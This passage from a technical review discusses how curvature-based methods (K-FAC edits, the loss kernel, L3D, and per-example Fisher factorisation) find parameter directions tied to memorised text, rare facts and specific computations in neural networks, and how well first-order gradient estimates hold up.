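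If each of a thousand inputs has its own direction like $b$, the behavioural Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand of 0.1. A cutoff of 0.5 then keeps only $a$, and for every input it discards the direction that matters most on that input.

An eigenvalue of exactly zero is safer, because the direction is then null on every input in the probe set, but the direction may still matter on other inputs. If $b$ affects one input in a thousand, a random sample of 512 inputs (the size of Huang and colleagues' probe sets) has a 60 per cent chance of containing none of the inputs that $b$ affects, and $b$ would then have an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

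The last column of the table is a measure that Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, use to tell such cases apart. If $c_i$ is the curvature along a direction on input $i$, the participation ratio over $n$ inputs is

$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

It is 1 when all inputs contribute equally and $1/n$ when only one contributes. (The participation ratio of the previous section has the same form but counts eigenvalues.)

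### Kronecker-factored curvature

Looking for directions like $b$ in a large model requires a full set of directions ordered by curvature, and Lanczos iteration cannot supply one at that size. Even a single weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a curvature matrix with $10^{12}$ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces that matrix with two matrices of a million entries each. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training.

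K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix, which for a network that outputs probabilities is the behavioural Hessian with KL divergence as the measure of change. On one input, the gradient with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i a_j$, where $a$ is the vector of incoming activations and $g$ the gradient with respect to the numbers that come out of $W$. The entry of the curvature matrix for the weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is therefore the average of $g_i g_k a_j a_l$ over the data. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

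$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\, a_j a_l] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l] \;=\; G_{ik}\,A_{jl}.$$

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use it to split a weight matrix into components:

1. Run text through the model and record the activations $a$ that enter $W$ at each position.
2. At each position, draw a next token from the model's own predictions, and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on that token. No labels are necessary.
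3. Average the products of the activations to get $A$ and those of the gradients to get $G$. These are covariance matrices, except that nobody subtracts the means.
4. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.
5. Form the rank-one matrix $u_i v_j^\top$ for every pair. It reads the activations along $v_j$ and writes along $u_i$, and its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
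6. Sort the pairs by $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

The weight matrix is a weighted sum of these components, $W = \sum_{ij} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$, with coefficients $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$. Setting $C_{ij}$ to zero removes the component $u_i v_j^\top$.

Martens and Grosse call the replacement in the formula a major approximation that is unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions. They found that it still captured the coarse structure of the true matrix in a small network that classifies digits.

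K-FAC can give the wrong curvature for individual weights, as the two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows. With squared difference as the measure of change, the input $x$ has $a = (1,0)$ and $g = (3,0)$, and $x'$ has $a = (0,1)$ and $g = (3,5)$. The exact curvature is zero for $W_{21}$, since its gradient is zero on both inputs, and 12.5 for $W_{22}$. K-FAC gives 6.25 for both. The second neuron is on only when the second input number is nonzero, but K-FAC loses this connection because it averages $A$ and $G$ separately. The exact matrix for the four weights in $W$ has eigenvalues 17, 4.5, 0 and 0. K-FAC's eigenvalues are about 9.2, 9.2, 1.5 and 1.5, so its matrix has no null directions.

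K-FAC can instead underestimate the curvature of rarely used directions. Suppose $b$ is a rank-one component whose activations and gradients are both nonzero only on the same one input in a thousand. K-FAC averages each separately and multiplies the averages, so it applies the factor of 1/1,000 twice and gives a curvature of 0.0001 instead of 0.1. If only the activations are rare and the gradients are equally large on every input, K-FAC gives the correct 0.1. A component may therefore be near the bottom of a K-FAC ordering because it is rarely used, even if its true average curvature would place it higher.

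### Removing flat components from a language model

Memorised text is a natural place to look for directions like $b$, because the weights that help a language model recite one passage may do nothing on other text. Earlier studies found that the loss on an individual memorised example is unusually sharp. Merullo and colleagues proposed that these sharp directions differ from example to example, so that over a whole dataset they look flatter than the directions that many inputs share. They write that the differing directions largely cancel in the average, but strictly the averaging dilutes them, since all the terms are squares and cannot be negative.

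They tested the idea on OLMo-2, a family of language models whose training data is public. For memorised text, they collected training passages where the model, given 64 tokens, reproduces the next 48 exactly, and well-known quotations where it completes the last eight tokens. Before any editing, activations in the 22nd layer of the 7-billion-parameter model were 23 per cent stronger on memorised text than on other text along the flattest half of the eigenvectors. Along the tenth with the highest curvature, they were 26 per cent stronger on other text.

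The edit keeps the sharpest components that together account for 60 per cent of the total estimated curvature, and removes the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two of the three feedforward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and compared it with two other methods. The first splits a matrix into rank-one pieces using singular value decomposition (SVD), which doesn't use data or curvature, and drops the smallest pieces. The second, Balanced Subnet, was built to remove memorised text, and uses examples of the text to forget to learn which individual weights to delete.

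| Model | Edit | Pretraining text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B | Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
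| 1B | Balanced Subnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

Merullo and colleagues held back the pretraining passages in the table when choosing the settings of the edits, and used the quotations only for testing. Balanced Subnet learned from one set of passages and did much worse on the quotations, as one would expect if each memorised text has its own directions.

The components that K-FAC ranks as flattest still matter. Removing them almost eliminated recitation of the pretraining text. It also raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on ordinary text by a fifth, which corresponds to an extra loss of about 0.18 per token. But zeroing millions of coefficients is a large step, and the experiment doesn't measure the curvature on any single passage. The results are consistent with $b$ being sharp on its own input, but they don't prove it.

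The SVD results complicate the case for curvature. On the 7-billion-parameter model, SVD did about as well as K-FAC and raised perplexity slightly less, though it doesn't use curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's large singular directions may happen to line up with the main directions of its activations, which would make the two orderings similar, but they did not test this directly. K-FAC did better on the quotations with the smaller model, and they found incoherent text in two of the SVD edit's sample generations and none of K-FAC's. These differences are weak evidence that curvature is the better guide.

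K-FAC orders the components without labelled examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues did use such examples to choose which layers to edit, trying many combinations and checking how much recitation each one suppressed. They also expect that memorised text could resurface with further training, so they do not claim to have deleted it.

### Facts, arithmetic and logic

What else depends on the flat components? Merullo and colleagues ran the edited 7-billion-parameter model on a range of benchmarks and compared its scores with the original's:

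| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The facts fit the example with $b$ well. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78 per cent. (The frequency ranking came from an earlier model with different training data, so it is only approximate.)

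Arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics part of a broad knowledge test fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may have a precise mechanism for calculation that each problem uses in a narrow way. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate, and note that low curvature could belong to sophisticated structure as easily as to rote learning. Deleting flat components therefore risks removing an algorithm the model uses.

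The range for logic also covers selected benchmarks. In a larger collection of reasoning tasks, the model's score rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent on evaluating Boolean expressions, but fell from 62.4 to 39.6 on counting objects and from 70.8 to 62.4 on following navigation instructions. Counting is linked to arithmetic, so this doesn't contradict the general pattern, but it would be too simple to say that reasoning survives.

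### Image classifiers with false labels

To plant memorised examples in an image classifier, Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on the images. The network can fit the random labels only by memorising them. After training, they edited the first and last of the network's twelve blocks, keeping 75 per cent of the estimated curvature.

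| Edit | False labels reproduced | True labels recovered on the same images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

This is better evidence than the language-model result in one respect, because the edited network usually gives the right answer on the mislabelled images rather than just failing on them. The features for recognising those images were therefore intact, and the flat components had been overriding them. K-FAC also outperforms SVD more clearly here.

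Bernstein and colleagues checked the explanation with the exact Fisher matrix for each layer, which is feasible in a small network. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the top 45 or so eigenvectors in the first layer, the network kept nearly all its accuracy on photographs but gave fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images the labels it had learned for them. The participation ratios fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom, where the noise images contributed most. In this case, the flat directions were ones that few inputs use. In the last layer, though, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together throughout as the researchers restored eigenvectors.

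In the test with false labels on real photographs, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio across the whole spectrum, yet the first-layer edit still affected them differently. So the dilution of rare directions can't fully explain the difference, at least for this kind of memorisation. The result also depended on which images were used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a later layer, the edit separated the two groups well when the matrix came from correctly labelled images only, and less well when it included the mislabelled ones.

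They also removed the sharpest directions of a single image's Fisher matrix from the weights. This tests a direction like $b$ more directly than editing the flattest directions of an averaged matrix. Other images were mostly unaffected. Removing nine directions for a photograph lowered test accuracy only from 84.3 to 83.1 per cent. But removing nine directions for one noise image cut accuracy on the whole noise set from 100 to 75.6 per cent, so the noise images do not each depend on a separate set of directions.

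A simple linear model shows why useful features can end up among the flat directions too. Bernstein and colleagues combine informative features with $d$ noise features of variance 1 and fit them all to labels, some of which are false. An informative feature separates from the noise in the spectrum only if its variance exceeds about $1 + \sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples minus the number of informative features. With 100 noise features and $m = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. An informative feature with a variance of 1.2 therefore mixes with the noise, and an edit that removes flat directions removes part of it. When few labels are false, the best choice in this model is to remove nothing.

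### The loss kernel

An average over inputs hides directions like $b$, but one can average over perturbations instead and keep the inputs separate. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, perturb the weights many times and record how the loss on each input varies. For two inputs $z$ and $z'$, the kernel is the covariance of their losses:

$$K(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(z'; w)\big].$$

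If the losses on two inputs rise and fall together, they are sensitive to the same changes in the weights. The diagonal entry $K(z,z)$ is the variance of the loss on input $z$, so it measures how sensitive that loss is to such changes.

The perturbed weights $w$ come from a distribution that favours low training loss and closeness to the trained weights $w^*$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\Big),$$

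where $L_n$ is the total loss on $n$ training examples, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two preferences. To draw samples, Adam and colleagues start at $w^*$ and take many small steps. Each step follows the loss gradient on a random batch, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise.

The effect of $b$ would be clear in the kernel. Suppose the perturbations have the same typical size along $a$ and $b$, and every input's loss is at its minimum at $w^*$. An ordinary input's loss varies only with movement along $a$. The special input's loss also varies with movement along $b$, where its curvature is 100 times as great as along $a$, so its loss has about 10,000 times the variance of an ordinary input's loss. The ordinary inputs' losses have a correlation of 1 with one another but only about 0.01 with the special input's loss.

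Adam and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. They expected zero covariance between the tasks if the tasks used separate weights, because the sampling distribution would then split into independent parts. The covariances between tasks clustered narrowly around zero, and those within a task were much larger. A map of the kernel showed a cluster for each operation and a small third one for divisions of zero. However, zero covariance does not prove that the tasks use separate weights.

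In Inception-v1, an image classifier, images with correlated losses often shared a colour, a texture or a type of object. The kernel separated animals from things and grouped dogs, primates and birds within the animals. This structure broadly matched the category hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels.

The most relevant test for flatness again uses mislabelled images. After training with 1,000 of them, the loss on a mislabelled image had an average variance of 2.138, against 1.112 for the others. Ranking images by this variance detected the mislabelled ones with a score of 95.8, where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is chance. Unlike the edits, this test shows that memorised inputs are more sensitive than others to perturbations that keep the total loss low, even though the components they depend on look flat on average.

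The kernel shows which inputs respond together, but not which parameter direction they respond to. It is computed from the loss against the correct answer, so it misses output changes that don't affect that loss. Noise in the final layer can also create false patterns, because it moves the losses of all images with the same label together. Adam and colleagues could recover every image's label from an untrained network because of this noise. They removed links between images with the same label before drawing their maps.

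Low values of $\gamma$ grouped images by colour, and higher values grouped them by category. The main ImageNet experiment used $n\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 4{,}000$. With these values, in a quadratic approximation, the pull towards $w^*$ is stronger than the pull towards low loss in any direction with an average curvature below 200. The perturbations are therefore probably close to random noise along most directions, and the loss stays low mainly because they are small.

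### Flat for the whole, steep for a task

A direction can also look flat because effects of opposite sign cancel. Suppose moving a distance $s$ along some direction changes the loss on one task to $1 - s$ and on another to $1 + s$. The average stays at 1 for every $s$, although one task improves and the other gets worse. This can happen with a training loss but not with the behavioural loss, because both changes are departures from the original network's behaviour and so increase it.

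In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola argue that this happens in large pretrained models. Pretraining averages over many tasks, so the pretraining loss can be flat even where the loss on each task is steep. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each weight and measured the share of perturbed copies that matched or beat the original model. Between their smallest and largest models, that share rose from 0 to 64 per cent on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and from 8 to 60 per cent on an arithmetic puzzle. The copies' rankings on different tasks were also less correlated in larger models, which Gan and Isola interpret as specialisation.

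Their small experiment suggests that the specialists come from training on varied data. They trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, such as waves and straight lines, and then perturbed it. The perturbed copies continued a straight line in many different ways, some better than the original. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, and perturbing it brought no benefit.

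The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. In their main measurements of density and specialisation, Gan and Isola sampled tokens at random according to each model's probabilities. A copy no better than the original would then match or beat it about half the time, and if the copies' scores differed only by luck, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated. The rise from zero may partly reflect larger models' better tolerance of noise of this size. Copies chosen for their scores on 200 training problems also did better on separate test problems, which is stronger evidence because luck can't explain it.

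Some of the improvement is superficial, though. With a 3-billion-parameter model, voting among the best 50 copies gave 86.7 per cent on GSM8K. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but put in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems that it had got wrong. Dufour and colleagues matched most of the gains by adding noise to the logits. They also found that ordinary random sampling with a vote does about as well on strong models, while choosing the best copies still helps on weaker ones. Their results suggest that useful structure near the pretrained weights isn't needed to explain the gains, though it may still exist.

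Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search on 18 models in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. For each model, they drew 300 random perturbations at several noise scales, kept the 20 best perturbed copies and tested them on new problems. On GSM8K, 12 of the models had copies that still beat the original, and on average a fifth of the chosen copies did.

They then looked for copies that were better at nine specific behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying a simple rule to the input. To measure how precisely a model must change to show a behaviour, they trained a constant vector to add to each layer's activations, then rescaled and rotated it until the benefit faded. Random search never succeeded in the quarter of cases with the least room for such changes, and it succeeded in 17 per cent of the quarter with the most. Improvements for these behaviours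 therefore exist near the pretrained weights, but few of them are "dense", and random search mostly finds the ones that tolerate an imprecise change.

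## Finding directions that matter for only some inputs

Averaging over inputs can hide parameter directions that matter for only a few of them. Chrisman and colleagues designed Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) to find these directions. L3D computes a separate gradient for each input, then learns a small set of parameter directions so that it can rebuild each gradient from only a few of them.

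### A gradient for each pair of outputs

The behavioural loss is no use here, because it is at its minimum at the original parameters and its gradient there is zero on every input. L3D instead takes the divergence $D$ between the output on an input $x$ and some other output $y_r$, the reference, and differentiates it at the trained parameters $\theta^*$. By the chain rule,

$$g(x, y_r) = \nabla_\theta D\big(f(x,\theta),\, y_r\big)\Big|_{\theta^*} = J(x)^\top u, \qquad u = \nabla_y D(y, y_r)\Big|_{y = f(x,\theta^*)}.$$

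The vector $u$ has one entry per output number and points in the direction of output change that increases the divergence fastest. For half the squared difference, $u$ is $f(x,\theta^*) - y_r$. For KL divergence with the reference distribution as the first argument and logits as outputs, $u$ is the difference between the two probability distributions.

To first order, a small step $d$ changes the divergence for that pair by $g \cdot d = u \cdot (J(x)d)$, which is zero whenever $d$ is orthogonal to $g$. Every direction that is null on $x$ is orthogonal to $g$.

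But the output itself may still move. If the output is $(1, 0)$ and the reference is $(0, 0)$, then $u = (1, 0)$, and a step that moves the output towards $(1, 0.1)$ goes undetected because the output moves at right angles to $u$. If the reference is $(1, -1)$ instead, then $u = (0, 1)$ and the same step is detected. We can conclude that a direction at right angles to all the gradients is null on $x$ only when the vectors $u$ for several references span the output space.

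Chrisman and colleagues considered three kinds of reference output. A uniform output, with the same value in every entry, would favour directions that affect unusually high or low outputs. An average output could lose the correlations between output numbers and might not resemble anything the network produces. They chose the third option, the network's output on another, randomly drawn input, so that $u$ reflects a difference between two outputs the network produces, although the random choice makes the gradients noisier. The researchers did not compare the options rigorously, but all three seemed to work in early toy prototypes.

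The two-neuron network outputs 3 on $x$ and 11 on $x'$. If we use each output as the reference for the other input, the gradients are $(-24, 0, 0, 0, -8, 0)$ for $x$ and $(0, 24, 0, 40, 16, 8)$ for $x'$. Because this network outputs a single number, changing the reference can only rescale or flip each gradient. In a language model with thousands of logits, changing the reference can also change the gradient's direction in other ways.

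### Rebuilding the gradients from a few directions

Suppose we want $n$ directions in a space of $P$ parameters. L3D learns two matrices: $V^{\text{in}}$, which turns a gradient into $n$ coefficients, and $V^{\text{out}}$, whose $n$ columns are the directions. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of inputs, pair each with a random reference and compute the gradients $g$.
2. Compute the coefficients $V^{\text{in}}g$ for each gradient.
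3. Keep the coefficients with the largest absolute values in the batch and set the rest to zero. Chrisman and colleagues always keep a tenth.
4. Multiply the remaining coefficients by $V^{\text{out}}$ to get the rebuilt gradients $\hat g$.
5. Adjust both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error $\|g - \hat g\| / \|g\|$, then rescale the columns of $V^{\text{out}}$ to length 1.

The selection in step 3 runs over the whole batch, so one input may use several directions and another none. With 100 directions, an input uses ten on average.

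For the two-neuron network, the directions $(3,0,0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,3,0,5,2,1)$, each scaled to length 1, are enough. If $V^{\text{in}}$ takes the dot product with each, the gradient on $x$ has coefficients of about $-25.3$ and $-2.6$. The second coefficient is nonzero because the two directions are not quite orthogonal. Keeping only the first coefficient reconstructs the gradient exactly.

Storing a hundred full-size directions would take a lot of memory, so L3D restricts each one to low rank with a Tucker decomposition. For a weight matrix, each direction is the product of three matrices, with a small core between two thin ones. With a 25-by-25 core, a direction for a 250-by-250 matrix takes 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500. Chrisman and colleagues also expect the directions to have low rank because a circuit that only some inputs use should process fewer features than the whole model does.

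To measure how much direction $k$ matters for an input, they average the size of its coefficient over many references:

$$I(x, k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \big|V^{\text{in}}_k\, g(x, y_r)\big|.$$

L3D does not require its directions to add up to the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) contrasts it with other parameter decompositions, which reconstruct the weights.

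### Superposition

Eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian are always at right angles to one another, but L3D's directions need not be. This matters if networks pack their features in at oblique angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to copy a list of input features through a narrower hidden layer:

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

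Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden layer. The network has five features but only two hidden dimensions, which have room for only two perpendicular directions. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important and ignored the rest. When features were more often absent, it represented more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four features, as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

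Superposition causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if the columns have length 1, a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's output before the ReLU and subtracts 0.81 from each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones. This filtering works less well when several features are present at once, so superposition helps only for features that are rarely active together. Higher dimensions have far more room for features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, where directions overlap and some features are still left out, from full representation, where every feature has a direction.

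Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, the weights that handle different features probably overlap too.

### Toy models with known circuits

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks in which few features are active at a time, so they could predict which directions it should find.

The simplest is the copying network with five features and two hidden dimensions. Given five rank-one directions, L3D assigned one to each feature, and each direction included both the weights that encode the feature and those that decode it. The encoding part of each direction was almost exactly parallel to the network's own encoding weights. The reconstruction error was 19 per cent, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active in the same input. By the formula above, the part of the gradient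 that the reconstruction misses is 19 per cent as long as the gradient itself, or about 4 per cent of its squared length.

In that network each weight still belongs to a single feature. Another network, whose circuits share weights, was trained to compute $Ax$, where $A$ is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. It has ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, and every input contributes to every output through the same hidden units. L3D found one direction per input feature, with an error of 6.4 per cent. Multiplying the encoding and decoding weights within each direction gave estimates of the entries of $A$, up to scale, that matched the true values with an $r^2$ of 0.92. This is the most convincing toy result, because the method recovered numbers that are not visible in any individual weight.

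The next network had 30 input features in six groups of five, and the features in a group were always active together. One would expect six directions of rank five. L3D used six of its eight rank-three directions, one for each group. Without spare directions, training often converged to a worse solution. Rank-one directions did nearly as well as rank-five ones, so the rank that L3D needs does not reliably indicate how many features a circuit handles. One possible reason is that the active inputs were all positive. If five values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the single direction $(1,1,1,1,1)$ captures 80 per cent of their average squared length.

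These three tasks are close to linear, apart from the ReLU. The last network had four hidden layers of ten neurons with a smooth nonlinearity, and learned to square each of five inputs. L3D again found one direction per input, but the error rose to 32 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues blame much of this on the top-k setting, because keeping a tenth of the coefficients with five directions allows only half a direction per input vector on average. But the copying network had the same limit and an error of 19 per cent, so the harder task probably explains part of the gap. With three directions, L3D covered three of the five inputs. The error fell as they raised the number of directions from three to 15, but this also let each input vector use five times as many directions on average, so it is hard to tell which change reduced the error.

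### Moving along one direction

A good reconstruction shows that the directions describe the gradients. Chrisman and colleagues tested whether they also isolate computations by moving the weights a distance $\delta$ along one direction and comparing the outputs on 1,000 inputs before and after.

In the copying network, a step along one feature's direction mainly changed the outputs on inputs where that feature was active. It also slightly changed the outputs on inputs containing features that interfere with it. Moving far enough along the direction switched the feature's computation off completely.

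The squaring network is a harder test because its output depends on the weights in a more complicated way. Here too, a step along one direction changed the relevant outputs a lot and the rest only a little. Much larger steps began to disturb other outputs, though the relevant ones still changed far more. Moving along two directions at once changed the corresponding outputs mostly independently of each other.

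### One block of a language model and one of an image classifier

Chrisman and colleagues then decomposed a single attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They learned 100 directions from 10,000 passages of 16 tokens each, with a reconstruction error of 40 per cent. They suspect that 100 directions were too few. The rank limit of 25 is unlikely to be the main cause of the error, because a weight matrix's gradient on a 16-token passage has a rank of at most 16.

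Each direction was interpreted from the passages where its impact was greatest and the logits that changed fastest along it. One direction had its greatest impact on passages ending in "Thank", and the fastest-changing logit was the one for "you". Another had a large impact after both "shook his", which was followed by "head", and "look at each", which was followed by "other". Other directions were less specific. One of those shown had its coefficient selected for 41 per cent of inputs, and its top passages had little in common beyond friends, toys and play.

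Chrisman and colleagues describe the ten directions in their main table as "cherry-picked". They list the rest in an appendix and judge that most are interpretable, corresponding to, for example, a phrase or a point of grammar. Nobody rated the directions blind or compared them with random groups of passages, so this evidence is qualitative. Children's stories are also full of stock phrases, which makes it easy to find a theme in five passages.

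In one block of MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, the error was lower, at 23 per cent, but 40 per cent of the directions were never used and many of the others were harder to interpret. Some responded to certain animal faces, colours or backgrounds. A low reconstruction error evidently does not guarantee directions that people can understand. (The text gives the attention block as number 7 and the image classifier's as number 4, while the lists of weights have them the other way round.)

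For these two models, the study reports only derivatives. The parameters were not actually moved along the directions, so it is unknown whether the directions stay selective over any distance.

### Factorising one Fisher matrix per input

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, take a similar approach but decompose a matrix for each input instead of a gradient. The matrix is the Fisher information matrix on that input alone,

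$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y|x)^\top\big],$$

which predicts the KL divergence after a small step $d$ as $\frac12 d^\top F(x)\,d$. They approximate every such matrix as a sum of shared rank-one matrices with non-negative weights:

$$F(x_i) \approx \sum_j w_{ij}\, h_j h_j^\top, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0.$$

Each $h_j$ is a parameter direction, and $w_{ij}$ measures how much input $i$ depends on it.

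This needs no reference output, because $F(x)$ measures changes to the whole predicted distribution. It also weights inputs differently from L3D. When a model is nearly certain of its answer, $F(x)$ is close to zero, but an L3D gradient is typically still large if the reference is a different answer. Matena and Raffel scale every matrix to the same size before factorising, so that unusual inputs with large matrices do not dominate.

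For a model with billions of parameters, one of these matrices would have quintillions of entries. The method therefore stores it as a short list of gradient vectors and compresses each vector by random projection, typically to about 16,000 numbers. It then recovers a direction in parameter space by searching for a sparse vector consistent with the compressed one, on the assumption that the direction involves few weights.

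In the version published in 2026, Matena and Raffel test the method on a language model with 360 million parameters. People shown the top inputs for a component found a common theme in 78 per cent of cases on a topic-classification task and 90 per cent on trivia questions, compared with 3 and 1 per cent for random groups of inputs. This control makes the evidence for interpretable directions much stronger than the evidence from L3D.

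They also moved the weights along 128 randomly chosen directions (32 for one task). For each direction, they divided the average KL divergence on its top 16 inputs by the average on random inputs. The table shows the typical ratio for their method and for two others that use less compute. One factorises only the gradient for the predicted answer, and the other clusters those gradients.

| Task | Possible answers | Fisher matrices | Predicted-answer gradients | Gradient clusters |
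|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.8 |
| Topic | 10 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 |
| Purpose of a request | 151 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Trivia | Whole vocabulary | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 |

The top inputs had slightly smaller Fisher matrices than average, so they were not simply more sensitive in general. Matena and Raffel tried both signs of each direction and kept the better result, which inflates the ratios somewhat but could hardly produce a factor of 45.

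Predicted-answer gradients give slightly more selective directions. But on the topic task, 95 per cent of their components had top inputs that all shared one predicted answer, compared with 36 per cent for the Fisher matrices. The gradients therefore tend to miss influences that favour an answer the model does not predict. This supports comparing each output with a variety of others, as L3D does.

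Neither method determines how many directions a network has. As Matena and Raffel allowed more components, general components tended to split into several specific ones, and the reconstruction kept improving up to the largest number of components they tried.

### When do local gradients predict larger changes?

Both methods find directions from derivatives at a single point. Chrisman and colleagues are somewhat surprised that local gradients work as well as they do, and suspect the reason is that large models have spare parameters. They warn that the approximation might fail if a future training method used parameters more efficiently.

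*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* provides the most direct check of first-order predictions for weight changes in large models. It adds random noise to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model and compares the next tokens the model then prefers with those predicted by a first-order approximation. At the noise level in the paper's experiments, the prediction reproduced 89.7 per cent of the changes, and agreement declined as the noise grew. But random noise spreads a step over all directions, so the result may not hold for an intervention that puts the whole step into one.

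Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, took larger steps along directions learned from training gradients. The method resembles L3D, but it uses the gradient of the training loss on each document and first rescales the gradients by curvature so that steep directions do not dominate. Rosser applied it to 2.2 million trainable parameters added to a 4-billion-parameter language model. Steps along one direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent, and steps the other way lowered it to zero. Steps along another direction raised the share of yes-or-no answers from 39 to only 51 per cent, and large steps made the model incoherent. The increases are better evidence than the decreases, because Rosser picked the best of five step sizes in each direction and a damaged model will also stop producing lists. Most of the 500 directions were noise or mixtures too broad to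 interpret.

There is much more evidence about activations than about weights. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activation with its value on a different input and measure the effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates that effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. On a single input, a weight change affects the output through the shift it causes in the activations, so the errors in this estimate should also affect predictions about weights when the shifts are as large as those in patching.

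An early study, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), found that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the measured effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang measured the error in 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows five of these combinations and gives the average error on the five most important components as a percentage of the range of true effects. The other columns show the error after a correction for curvature, applied either once or in five smaller steps.

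| Model and task | First order | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Model size does not predict the error, and the estimate for the same model can be accurate on one task and poor on another. In the third row, the change in activation was so large that a single correction made the estimate worse. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network. The curvature of the patched neuron itself was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of its effect on the output. A gradient-based estimate can therefore be wrong even when the component is nearly linear.

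They also propose a warning sign that requires no patching. If $\delta$ is the change in activation, $\hat\Delta$ the first-order estimate and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, the ratio

$$\frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

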